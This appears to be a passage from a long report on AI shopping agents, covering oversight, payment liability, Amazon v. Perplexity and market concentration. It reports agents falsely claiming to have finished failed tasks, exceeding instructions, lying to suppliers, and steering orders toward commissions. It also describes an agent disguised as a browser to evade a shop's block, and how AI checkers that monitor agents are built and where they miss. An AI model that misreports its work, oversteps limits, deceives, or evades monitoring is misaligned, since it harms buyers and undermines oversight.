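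**Spending reports.** A monthly report can reveal patterns that no single approval would, such as a run of orders from one shop or a subscription nobody uses. Reading it takes a few minutes, but the money has already been spent. The agent shouldn't write the report itself. In *CURA* (2026), an agent doing tasks on a desktop computer claimed at the end of 64 of its 71 failed runs that it had completed the task. Records from the bank or card network are more reliable, but they show only what the buyer paid and to whom.

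Feedback may make people better supervisors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain some of the gain. The researchers knew where the errors were, but to give similar feedback, a spending report would need data on what else was on sale when the agent placed each order.

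Anthropic has replaced most permission requests with a second AI model that checks each risky action before it happens. This checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the human testers had approved, and it didn't get worse as sessions went on. An earlier evaluation found that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had overstepped its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A similar checker for shopping might treat "sort out my trip" as permission to buy travel insurance.

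In the fifty-purchase example, a checker that caught half the errors in the small purchases would cut the loss from $44 to $26, but only if it blocked those orders itself or sent the agent to find another option. If it only flagged them to the buyer, the result would again depend on the buyer's attention. The AI check in Yan's study flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, and people still approved nearly half of them.

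Anthropic's checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has visited. This makes it hard for the agent or an attacker to manipulate the checker into approving something. A shopping checker built the same way could detect an order for three pairs instead of one, but not that the agent had passed over a better pair. To detect that, it would have to search the shops itself, which would cost more and expose it to the same sales techniques and planted instructions as the agent. If the assistant provider runs both models and earns the commission, it has little reason to build a checker that flags the $145 headphones.

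## Who is bound, and who pays, when an agent buys the wrong thing?

A buyer usually has to honour what their agent orders, even if the agent ignored an instruction. Whether the buyer can get the money back depends on the type of card, the country, and above all whether the payment counts as unauthorised. Legislators wrote most of these rules for people and for simpler software. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* notes that it is still unclear how courts will apply the laws on agency, product liability and consumer protection to AI.

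### How software can make a contract

A human assistant who buys headphones for someone is a legal agent. The assistant agrees to the job, owes duties to that person, and may have to pay for exceeding the person's instructions. Software can't agree to anything in this sense and has no money of its own. The law therefore treats an AI purchasing agent as a tool, and responsibility depends on who is using it.

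In the US, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has enacted. Massachusetts's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters reasoned that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They had preset software in mind but foresaw programs that could learn, and expected courts to adapt.

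The act also lets people cancel an order they placed by mistake on an automated site, such as by typing 10 instead of 1, if the site gave them no chance to correct the error, they act promptly and they haven't used the goods. It doesn't cover errors made by a buyer's software. If an agent orders ten pairs instead of one, the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is much less generous.

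A mistaken trade made by software can be hard to undo. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, not what a person watching the trades would have realised, and held that the trades were binding.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for countries to copy. Under article 7, the two sides can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions (UNCITRAL, 2025). Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to take them, even if the outcome was unexpected. If an agent orders headphones, that person would normally be the buyer rather than OpenAI or Meta. The law doesn't affect any claim the buyer has against the provider.

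Article 8, which is optional, prevents a shop from relying on an agent's order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. Suppose a shop lists $145 headphones at $1,450 by mistake and an agent buys them. The buyer would have a good case, because the shop should realise that nobody meant to pay that much. If the agent pays $165 when the buyer set a limit of $150, the shop has no reason to suspect a problem, so the order stands.

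No country appears to have enacted the model law. An overview by UNCITRAL (2026), dated September 1, tracks eleven of its model laws but not this one, and UNCITRAL (2026) lists enactments of other texts in 2025 but none of this one. Mauritius passed a similar law, the *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, in May 2026. It recognises contracts that automated systems make without human review, but it has no rule on unexpected actions and takes effect only on a date the government proclaims.

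### Why "unauthorised" is the decisive word

US law caps a credit card customer's loss from unauthorised payments at $50 or the value of what the thief obtained, whichever is lower, according to America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics*. A buyer whose agent charges $145 to a credit card therefore pays at most $50 if the charge was unauthorised and $145 if it wasn't. For debit cards, the loss is capped at $50, at $500 or not at all, depending on how soon the customer reports the problem, according to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. Carelessness by the customer doesn't raise these limits.

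Debit cards come under Regulation E, a US federal rule that defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else makes "without actual authority" and that brings the customer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or login to, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. If someone lends a friend a debit card for $20 of groceries and the friend spends $200, the whole $200 counts as authorised.

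Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from another law firm, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. Once a customer has given an agent the means to pay, the law presumes that its payments are authorised, even if they go beyond what the customer intended. Turning the agent off or complaining to its provider may not end that permission, because the rule requires the customer to notify the bank.

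This exclusion may not cover software, since it refers to a "person". A bank white paper reposted as Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* calls the question unclear. In the copy of the regulation published by Lexaris, "person" means a human being or an organisation.

This doubt probably helps buyers less than it seems to. If the agent is only the buyer's tool, the buyer made the payment and authorised it. If the assistant provider made the payment, the buyer gave that organisation access, so the exclusion applies. The buyer might still win by arguing that the provider received only a token for orders the buyer had approved, not general access to the account. That argument is untested, and it worries bank lawyers. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks have to pay under these rules.

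Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014) treats a charge as unauthorised only if the person using the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's own behaviour gives others good reason to believe someone may use the card. A buyer who connects a card to an agent and tells it to shop has arguably given it apparent authority, whatever private limit they set.

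Credit card customers have a second remedy, though. Goodwin points out that they may dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, even if the payment was authorised. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has no equivalent, so a credit card is safer to give an agent than a debit card.

The shop usually bears the cost of a chargeback, but it can contest one with evidence such as proof of delivery or a signed mandate. If the bank verified the cardholder at checkout, network rules often move fraud losses from the shop to the bank.

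In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. After a card theft, the payer loses at most €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK, unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. Someone who approves an exact amount with a fingerprint will struggle to deny consent later. Consent is less clear when a buyer sets limits in advance and the agent pays days later. A buyer who gave the agent their banking password may also have broken the bank's terms, and the bank could try to argue that this was gross negligence.

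### Four ways to end up with the wrong headphones

The table shows who would probably bear the loss if a consumer's agent bought from an online shop by card.

| What happened | US | EU and UK | What is untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent paid $165 against a $150 limit | Buyer, unless the shop takes a return or a credit card dispute succeeds | Shop refunds a return; buyer usually pays the postage | Whether breaking a private limit makes a payment unauthorised |
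| The agent bought the wrong model for $140 | Buyer, with the same exceptions | Shop refunds a return; buyer usually pays the postage | Whether the assistant provider owes anything |
| A fake shop took $89 and sent nothing | Fake shop's payment processor or its bank, if the buyer disputes the charge in time | Usually the same, through a chargeback | Whether deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its user |
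| The buyer regretted an order they had approved | Buyer, unless the shop takes returns | Shop refunds a return; buyer usually pays the postage | Little |

**Over the limit.** If the $150 cap was built into the payment token, the processor would reject the $165 charge and there would be nothing to dispute. A dispute can arise when the limit was only an instruction to the agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A mandate could show the bank what was authorised, but it might not help a shopper who used a debit card. Goodwin reads Regulation E to mean that the payment counts as authorised even when everyone agrees that the agent overspent.

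Under EU and UK law, a payer who authorises a card payment without knowing the exact amount can also ask their bank for a refund within eight weeks if the amount is more than they could reasonably have expected. The rule suits hotel and car-hire bills, and it might also apply when an agent pays $1,450 for headphones, though a claim over an extra $15 would be weak.

When an agent buys the wrong model of headphones, the customer has the hardest case to win against a bank, because the price was within the limit and the shop sent what the agent ordered. Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* describes a similar dispute, in which an agent misunderstands a preference and buys something more expensive. The customer may call the charge unauthorised, while the bank and the shop regard it as valid. A US buyer who paid by credit card could refuse the parcel or return it unopened, then argue that they never accepted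 the goods, but that argument probably fails if they have worn the headphones for a week.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that Regulation E leaves customers without their usual dispute rights when an agent orders the wrong item or quantity, and wants the CFPB to update the rule. The buyer would have a stronger case if a signed mandate had listed the acceptable product models, because the shop was supposed to check that list and would have trouble blaming the buyer for an order that didn't match.

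A fraudulent page might steal the buyer's payment details for a thief to use elsewhere. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if a fraudster tricked the customer into sharing account information and then used it to make the transfer. The guidance describes people being tricked, not their software. But if an agent's actions count as its user's when it buys something, it would be odd to treat the two as separate when a thief deceives the agent.

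A fake shop that takes $89 and sends nothing is different, because the payment to it was intended. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) that a payment induced by fraud can still be authorised. The buyer would instead dispute the charge because the goods never came. US law gives credit card customers that right, while debit card customers depend on the card network's chargeback rules.

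UK law also makes a credit card company share the seller's liability for most items that cost over £100 and up to £30,000, but an $89 pair would fall below the minimum. When fraudsters trick someone into paying, the UK's compulsory refund rules cover bank transfers but not card payments.

**A change of mind.** The US has no general federal right to return something bought online, so the buyer depends on the shop's policy. In the EU and the UK, a consumer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery and get back the price and the standard delivery charge. They don't have to give a reason, so they don't have to prove what they told the agent. This makes the right to cancel the most useful protection in the first two cases as well.

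However, the right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for fixed dates or goods made to order, and companies don't have it. Since people often use agents to book travel, it misses much of what agents buy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that customers who dislike their flight times or get the wrong hotel will seek refunds or chargebacks anyway. Some will blame the agent for a purchase they simply regret, and a shop can't easily prove otherwise.

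### Who should pay?

Officials have mostly identified the problem without proposing an answer. In June 2026, US Representative Bill Foster worried about whether the law was ready for "what happens when a payment goes off the rails", according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). In September, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller called trust the biggest barrier to shopping by agents and named liability among the open problems, according to Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants with chargebacks. Chargeflow also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has signalled that existing law applies. Existing law may well cover a provider that deceives its users, but that doesn't decide who pays for an honest mistake.

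The case for leaving losses with the user is that they chose the agent, set its limits and benefit when it finds a bargain. Shops also need to be able to rely on orders. If buyers could cancel whenever an agent disappointed them, they could let it take chances on final-sale goods and keep only the good results. But users can't inspect or repair the model, and their main safeguard, approving each order, works badly when there are many orders. Making users bear the losses would teach them to delegate less without improving the agents.

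One option is to make the assistant's provider pay, because it can correct a fault once for everybody. Suppose a bug costs buyers $20 on each of 100,000 orders. No single buyer is likely to sue over $20, but a provider facing a $2 million bill would fix the bug quickly. But deciding what counts as a fault is difficult. If someone asks for "something decent for the train" and dislikes the result, the provider would be paying for a difference in taste. It might respond by charging more, constantly asking for approval, or buying only from large shops with free returns.

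A narrower rule would avoid most of this by making the provider pay only when an order breaks a limit the buyer had recorded, such as a price or a list of models. The buyer in the $165 case would win, but the one who wanted something decent for the train would not. Disputes over recorded limits seem the easiest part of the problem to settle, because a mandate can show whether the agent broke the limit, so nobody has to reconstruct a conversation.

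Card networks could divide losses among providers, banks and shops by contract, as they already do for fraud. They can change their rules faster than a legislature can pass a law, and they already have a working system for disputes. Umoh reports in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that Mastercard is preparing for agents that overspend. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* says card issuers are under pressure to redefine authorisation and liability before agents are widely adopted.

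But buyers and small shops have little influence over these rules, and the networks earn fees on every purchase. A shop could end up paying for a mistake by an agent it had no part in choosing. The rules also cover only payments made on the network, so they wouldn't help someone whose agent paid in stablecoins.

### A duty of loyalty

None of these arrangements would help the buyer whose agent ordered the $145 headphones instead of the $119 pair to earn its provider a commission, because the order followed the buyer's instructions. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to put its users' interests ahead of its own and its partners', as a lawyer must for a client. The buyer could then claim the $26 they lost, or the provider might have to give up its $7.25 commission.

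Supporters can point out that buyers can't protect themselves without repeating the search they delegated. Customers seem to have noticed the problem. In September 2026, a group of global banks issued a statement warning about the safety of buying through agents (PYMNTS, *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*, 2026).

The main objection is that nobody can say exactly which headphones a loyal agent would have bought. Two honest agents might choose differently, and courts could face a dispute over every mediocre recommendation. A ban on letting commissions affect the choice would be easier to enforce, because an auditor could run the same request with and without the commission and compare the results. The ban might also end some free assistants by reducing the revenue that supports them.

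Enforcement would need audits of that kind, because complaints alone wouldn't deter a provider. Suppose buyers detect one biased order in ten. Over ten such orders, the provider collects $72.50 in commissions. Even if it pays the full $26 to the one buyer who complains, it keeps $46.50.

A duty of loyalty would also need limits. The agents that lied to suppliers about rival quotes in Andon Labs' simulations were serving their principal's interest in a low price, and a rule requiring only loyalty would encourage such lies.

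European lawyers have gone further than most in drafting rules for agents. The European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. It is now writing standard contract terms, a project due to run until March 2027, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. Companies could adopt these terms without waiting for a new law, but a provider that earns commissions would be free to leave them out.

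## Can a shop refuse to deal with a customer's agent?

In the US, a shop can forbid customers' agents in its terms of service and try to block them. But in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that Amazon probably couldn't use anti-hacking law against a provider whose software runs on the customer's own computer. The ruling may not protect providers of agents that run in the cloud, such as Meta's Muse.

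The question arises mainly for agents that use ordinary web pages, because a shop has to opt in before anyone can send it orders through a protocol. Agents using web pages placed most of the agent orders Forter saw in late November 2026.

### The lawsuit

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet. The browser's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from inside the customer's account. Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in 2024 to stop using shopping agents. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

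Much of the argument concerned the user-agent string, a label that identifies the program requesting a web page. Amazon wanted the label to show when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Perplexity declined and that Amazon accuses it of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that bypassed it, according to Amazon's court filings as described by the blog getcommit.dev.

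Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Perplexity had probably broken both laws, because Amazon had refused permission and the customer's permission wasn't enough. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. But the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon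 for Now* (2026).

Three judges heard the appeal in June. One suggested that the customer might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Another said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. The judges vacated the injunction on August 4.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review, and that their ruling could dominate an area with little case law (Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026)). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, but it settled only the injunction, and the lawsuit went back to the trial court.

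### Why the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon

If a customer tells the Assistant to find headphones under $150 on Amazon, the browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back the next step, such as clicking on the second result. The Assistant clicks, and the browser requests the next page. Perplexity's servers direct the shopping but never contact Amazon's. The court took this account largely from a brief led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity.

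To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The case depended on the meaning of "accessed". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a folder or database.

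The law applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation. The court held that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so the one gaining access had to be either the customer or Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court chose the customer, who gains access with the Assistant's help. Perplexity doesn't communicate with Amazon's servers directly, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't count as accessing them.

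On this view, Perplexity is like someone guiding a friend around a warehouse by phone. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers are not passive when they direct the Assistant inside password-protected pages. Amazon fairly described who makes most of the decisions, but the court read the law as depending on who enters the pages.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. The same definition of access applies in criminal cases. If Perplexity's access were unlawful, the customers who helped it could also be committing a crime, and the court doubted that Congress intended that.

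Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to operate on Facebook after being told to stop. Power Ventures combined people's social media accounts in one place and, like Perplexity, had its users' permission. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the court focused on whether Facebook had authorised the access and assumed that Power Ventures was the one gaining it. Power Ventures' systems had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook directly, without passing through a user's computer. Perplexity had a closer precedent in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to its users, although Perplexity's Assistant does more than collect data.

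| Product | What it did | What contacted the website | Access by the company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power Ventures | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook | The company's own systems | Yes, though the court assumed it |
| BrandTotal's extension | Copied data already on the user's computer | The user's browser | No |
| Comet's Assistant | Clicked through Amazon on instructions from Perplexity | The user's browser | Probably not |
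| Muse | Shops from a machine in Meta's cloud | Probably that machine | Untested |

The California claim failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but a claim under it still depends on which person gains access or causes it.

Amazon also had to show that it would suffer serious harm without the injunction. It argued that the Assistant might not find the best product or price. Experiments described earlier suggest that this happens, but the court thought customers would blame the assistant they had chosen, not Amazon. The court found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited and concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

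### What the ruling leaves open

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win its access claims under the two anti-hacking laws. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that a more autonomous agent, or one whose provider contacts the shop's servers directly, could lead to a different result. Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow the decision.

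Amazon can also turn to contract law. In a footnote, the judges wrote that their ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles wasn't hacking. But it then lost on the claim that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it.

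Amazon may find it harder to bring a contract claim against Perplexity. *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that Amazon's rules on agents address the customers who use them, not companies such as Perplexity. Amazon's most direct contract claim would therefore be against its own customers, and it probably wouldn't want to sue them over ordinary purchases. Suspending their accounts would be easier but would lose sales.

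If those customers are the ones who access Amazon, the ruling might lead Amazon to try using the anti-hacking law against them. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In discussing Amazon's claim against Perplexity, IAPP argues that under *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms isn't enough to count as hacking. If that is right, it should protect customers too. The court's concern about making criminals of ordinary users also supports protecting them.

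The ruling also leaves Amazon free to detect and block Comet's Assistant, though the August 2025 episode suggests that a determined provider may soon get round a block. Another open question is whether evading a block is itself unlawful. Wilson Sonsini lists several laws Amazon might try, including trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property (here, Amazon's servers), and US copyright law's ban on circumventing technical locks.

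### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant Muse in September 2026, less than two weeks after its launch. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant, and Meta hadn't done so. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. Muse still couldn't shop on Amazon over the Black Friday weekend.

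Meta describes a fairly careful design for Muse. Each person's agent runs on its own machine in Meta's cloud. That machine stores the login details for connected services, and other people's agents can't reach it. A separate program, Sentinel, has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet and decides when to ask the user for permission. Meta says Muse can't see passwords, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*. Stripe says Muse pays with the Link wallet or a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

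These measures protect the password and the card better than they protect the account. An agent that has logged in to an Amazon account may be able to read the addresses, past orders and saved cards stored there, and to order with a saved card instead of the single-use one. Perplexity says it stores Comet customers' login details on their own computers, but the Comet Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, and those may show what the customer has bought.

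Muse has also had at least one serious security flaw. In October, Meta fixed a bug that had let any program on a Mac take over the assistant and its connected accounts, according to Shopifreaks' *Latest E-commerce News & Updates* (2026). The bug came to light after the block, so it can't have been the reason, but a shop might reasonably worry about this kind of risk.

Muse's design also makes the *Perplexity* ruling less useful to Meta. Muse's browser probably runs on the cloud machine, so its requests would reach Amazon from Meta's computers, not the customer's laptop. Ropes & Gray and Cooley warn that the law may treat such a design differently. OpenAI's Dots also work from cloud computers, so they could face the same problem.

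Meta could reply that the customer is still the one shopping, only on a borrowed computer. Goldman mentions a copyright case that gives this some support. Cablevision recorded television programmes for customers on its own equipment, and a court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. That decision concerned a different law, and a recorder doesn't choose what to record. Even so, it would be odd if ordering the same headphones were lawful from a laptop but counted as hacking from a rented machine.

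Amazon has also resisted bots from companies other than Meta and Perplexity. During 2025, it added instructions to its site telling bots from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and others to stay away, according to Digiday. In November 2025, it extended these instructions to ChatGPT-User, the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information (Modern Retail, 2025). Such instructions work only if the bot obeys them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon now plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well.

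### The arguments for refusing and for admitting agents

Amazon's most convincing argument is that shops need to know when they are dealing with an agent. A shop that can't tell an agent from a person can't set suitable rate limits, look for hijacked accounts, or work out later who placed a disputed order. Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. Perplexity answers that an agent acts with its user's permissions. But a customer can delegate only the permissions they have, and permission to use a shop doesn't normally include permission to send an agent that hides what it is.

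Amazon also says it has invested for decades in its reviews, recommendations and delivery, and it objects to outside agents using them without its consent. Advertising pays for part of this, and agents may skip the adverts, so Amazon has a financial interest in refusing them. That is a weak reason for customers to accept the refusal, because they have always been free to ignore a shop's adverts.

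One argument for admitting agents is that some customers may depend on them, such as people who can't see well or have no time to shop. Perplexity says it is defending people's right to choose their own assistant. Blocking an agent can also cost the buyer money without their noticing. If Amazon sells suitable headphones for $119 and the best price elsewhere is $145, an agent that can't access Amazon may order the $145 pair and describe it as the best it found.

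Competition is the other concern, because Amazon makes shopping agents of its own and sends one, "Buy for Me", to other companies' websites. It says that outside agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Applied evenly, that principle would let any retailer refuse Amazon's agent too. (The next section considers what happens to competition more broadly.)

Goldman sees no easy answer, because website owners need the power to keep out hostile visitors but tend to claim more of it than they need. If any owner could make a visit illegal by forbidding it in the site's terms, ordinary browsing would carry legal risks that few people would think to check for.

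### Agents that identify themselves, shops that set terms

As a compromise, agents could identify themselves honestly and shops could publish the conditions on which they will serve them. Most of the technology exists, since the signed requests described earlier let a shop confirm which company sent an agent. A headphone shop might let agents read prices if they sign their requests, limit each one to one page a second, and ask the customer to confirm before the agent pays. It could treat agents that don't sign their requests as it treats other unknown bots. Customers could still choose their own assistant, and the shop would know which company to contact if something went wrong.

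Many retailers already work with AI companies, and Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents, have launched a Personal Agent Protocol for shopping agents (Shopifreaks' *Meta News & Updates* (2026)). Amazon may eventually accept shopping agents too. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* argues that keeping agents out suits Amazon while few people use them, but will become riskier as more people begin their shopping with an AI assistant.

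Shops may block agents that identify themselves. Perplexity refused to label the Assistant when Amazon wanted the label in order to block it. If identifying an agent only gets it blocked, providers will keep making their agents look like people, and shops will keep trying to catch them. The compromise therefore depends on shops admitting most agents that follow the rules. A shop with its own assistant might instead write terms that no rival could meet. Requiring the shop's own agent to meet the same terms would make this harder, but it wouldn't stop a shop from publishing no terms and refusing every agent but its own.

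## Will delegated buying concentrate markets?

A market is more concentrated when fewer firms or products account for most of its sales. Delegated buying could increase concentration, most plausibly by giving a few assistant providers control over what millions of buyers see. It could also reduce concentration if agents search widely enough to find small sellers that people overlook. Agents place under 1% of online orders, too few for sales data to settle the question yet, so most of the evidence comes from models and simulations.

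Products, sellers and assistant providers can each become concentrated without the others. If every agent bought the same headphones but from a hundred shops, one manufacturer would dominate and no shop would. Amazon would dominate instead if agents bought hundreds of models, from many manufacturers, but always through its site. A single assistant could also place all the orders and spread them evenly across products and shops. That market would look competitive, but the assistant's provider could redirect the orders with one update.

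### When agents make the same choice

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each percentage share of sales and adds up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and eight products with equal shares score 8 × 12.5² = 1,250. The 2023 US merger guidelines, which apply the index to firms, call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

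Suppose eight companies each make one pair of headphones. An assistant picks its favourite for 45% of buyers and splits the rest equally among the other seven, giving each about 7.86%. If everyone uses this assistant, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 45² + 7 × 7.86², or about 2,460.

If buyers instead divide equally among three assistants that are just as biased but have different favourites, each favourite gets (45 + 7.86 + 7.86)/3, or about 20.2% of sales, and the index falls to about 1,540. This happens because the biases partly cancel out, even though the assistants are no better at choosing.

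That works only if the favourites differ. In the ACES experiments described earlier, models often preferred different products and positions, but they all favoured whichever product carried the shop's "Overall Pick" badge. A badge like that could give competing assistants the same favourite, which would return the index to 2,460.

The effect also depends on how much people delegate. If a single assistant makes half the purchases and people spread the other half evenly, the index is about 1,550. If the assistant makes only 1% of purchases, the index is 1,250.1. The increase grows with the square of the agents' share, so it would barely show in today's sales data even if every agent chose the same way.

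But people don't usually spread their purchases evenly. If one best-seller already had 50% of sales among human shoppers, the index would start at about 2,860, and switching everyone to the biased assistant would lower it.

Similar choices by agents can also distort prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that in a large market, agents' mistakes do little harm to prices if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, so prices still reflect what people want. But if most agents overrate the same headphones, the manufacturer can charge more than they are worth, and its competitors may stop making pairs that people would have liked better.

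### The assistant provider as gatekeeper

Assistant providers are already concentrated. Muse led with 53% of agent orders in Forter's data for Black Friday week, and the shares give a concentration index of about 3,600 if OpenAI's two agents count as one provider. But Muse gained its lead in less than three months and could lose it as quickly.

A provider that controls access to buyers can charge merchants for it. Merchants could refuse OpenAI's 4% Instant Checkout fee because ChatGPT brought them few sales. Refusing would be much harder for a shop that got a quarter of its orders through one assistant. If the shop passed on the same 4% fee by raising its price for everyone, a $119 pair of headphones would cost about $1.20 more, including for people who never use the assistant.

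Advertising may move to the assistant. An agent can consider far more products than a person, so sellers have less reason to compete for human attention and more reason to pay whoever decides how agents rank products. Rothschild and colleagues consider some form of paid priority very likely wherever a few strong intermediaries match buyers with sellers.

A company that provides a buying agent and also sells goods can favour its own products. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which carry a user's instructions from shop to shop, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the shop supplies, much as a bowling alley supplies shoes. A shop's own agent may work better there because it can use data and tools that outside agents lack. It may also steer buyers towards the shop's products or never search other shops. The risk is greater if the shop blocks outside agents, as Amazon does.

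Defaults give large companies more influence over sellers. According to *Agentic commerce defaults* (Neely, 2026), Google told Shopify merchants in September that it would automatically include their eligible products in the checkout inside its AI services. Merchants had to apply for this checkout earlier in the year, but now those who would rather sell on their own sites have to turn it off. Amazon's "Buy for Me" likewise buys from other retailers unless they email Amazon to opt out. Automatic enrolment helps small shops that would not have got round to applying, but they may not know where their products are on sale.

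Buyers who switch assistants may have to leave behind the information their old one has gathered about them. Suppose an assistant has recorded that its user wears glasses, which shoe sizes fit them and which purchases they have returned. If giving a new assistant all this information takes three hours, and the user values an hour at $20, they have reason to accept up to $60 in worse deals before switching. Providers could shorten this process by letting users export their preferences. Much of the information would fit on a page of plain text that another language model could read, so the obstacle is more commercial than technical.

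An assistant may also improve as more people use it. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents' work produces data that improves the agents, and the company can copy the improvement to all of them at once. A provider that handles more orders would then learn faster than its competitors which products people return.

Closed systems have some advantages for buyers. Rothschild and colleagues compare them to app stores, which can filter out frauds and make good services easier to find, and they suggest that such a system could insure users against an agent's mistakes. But its owner, like the owner of an app store, could take a large share of the profit.

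### Vertical tacit collusion

A marketplace and its sellers could together harm buyers without agreeing to. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) calls this collusion vertical because the marketplace and the sellers do different jobs in the same supply chain, and tacit because they don't communicate.

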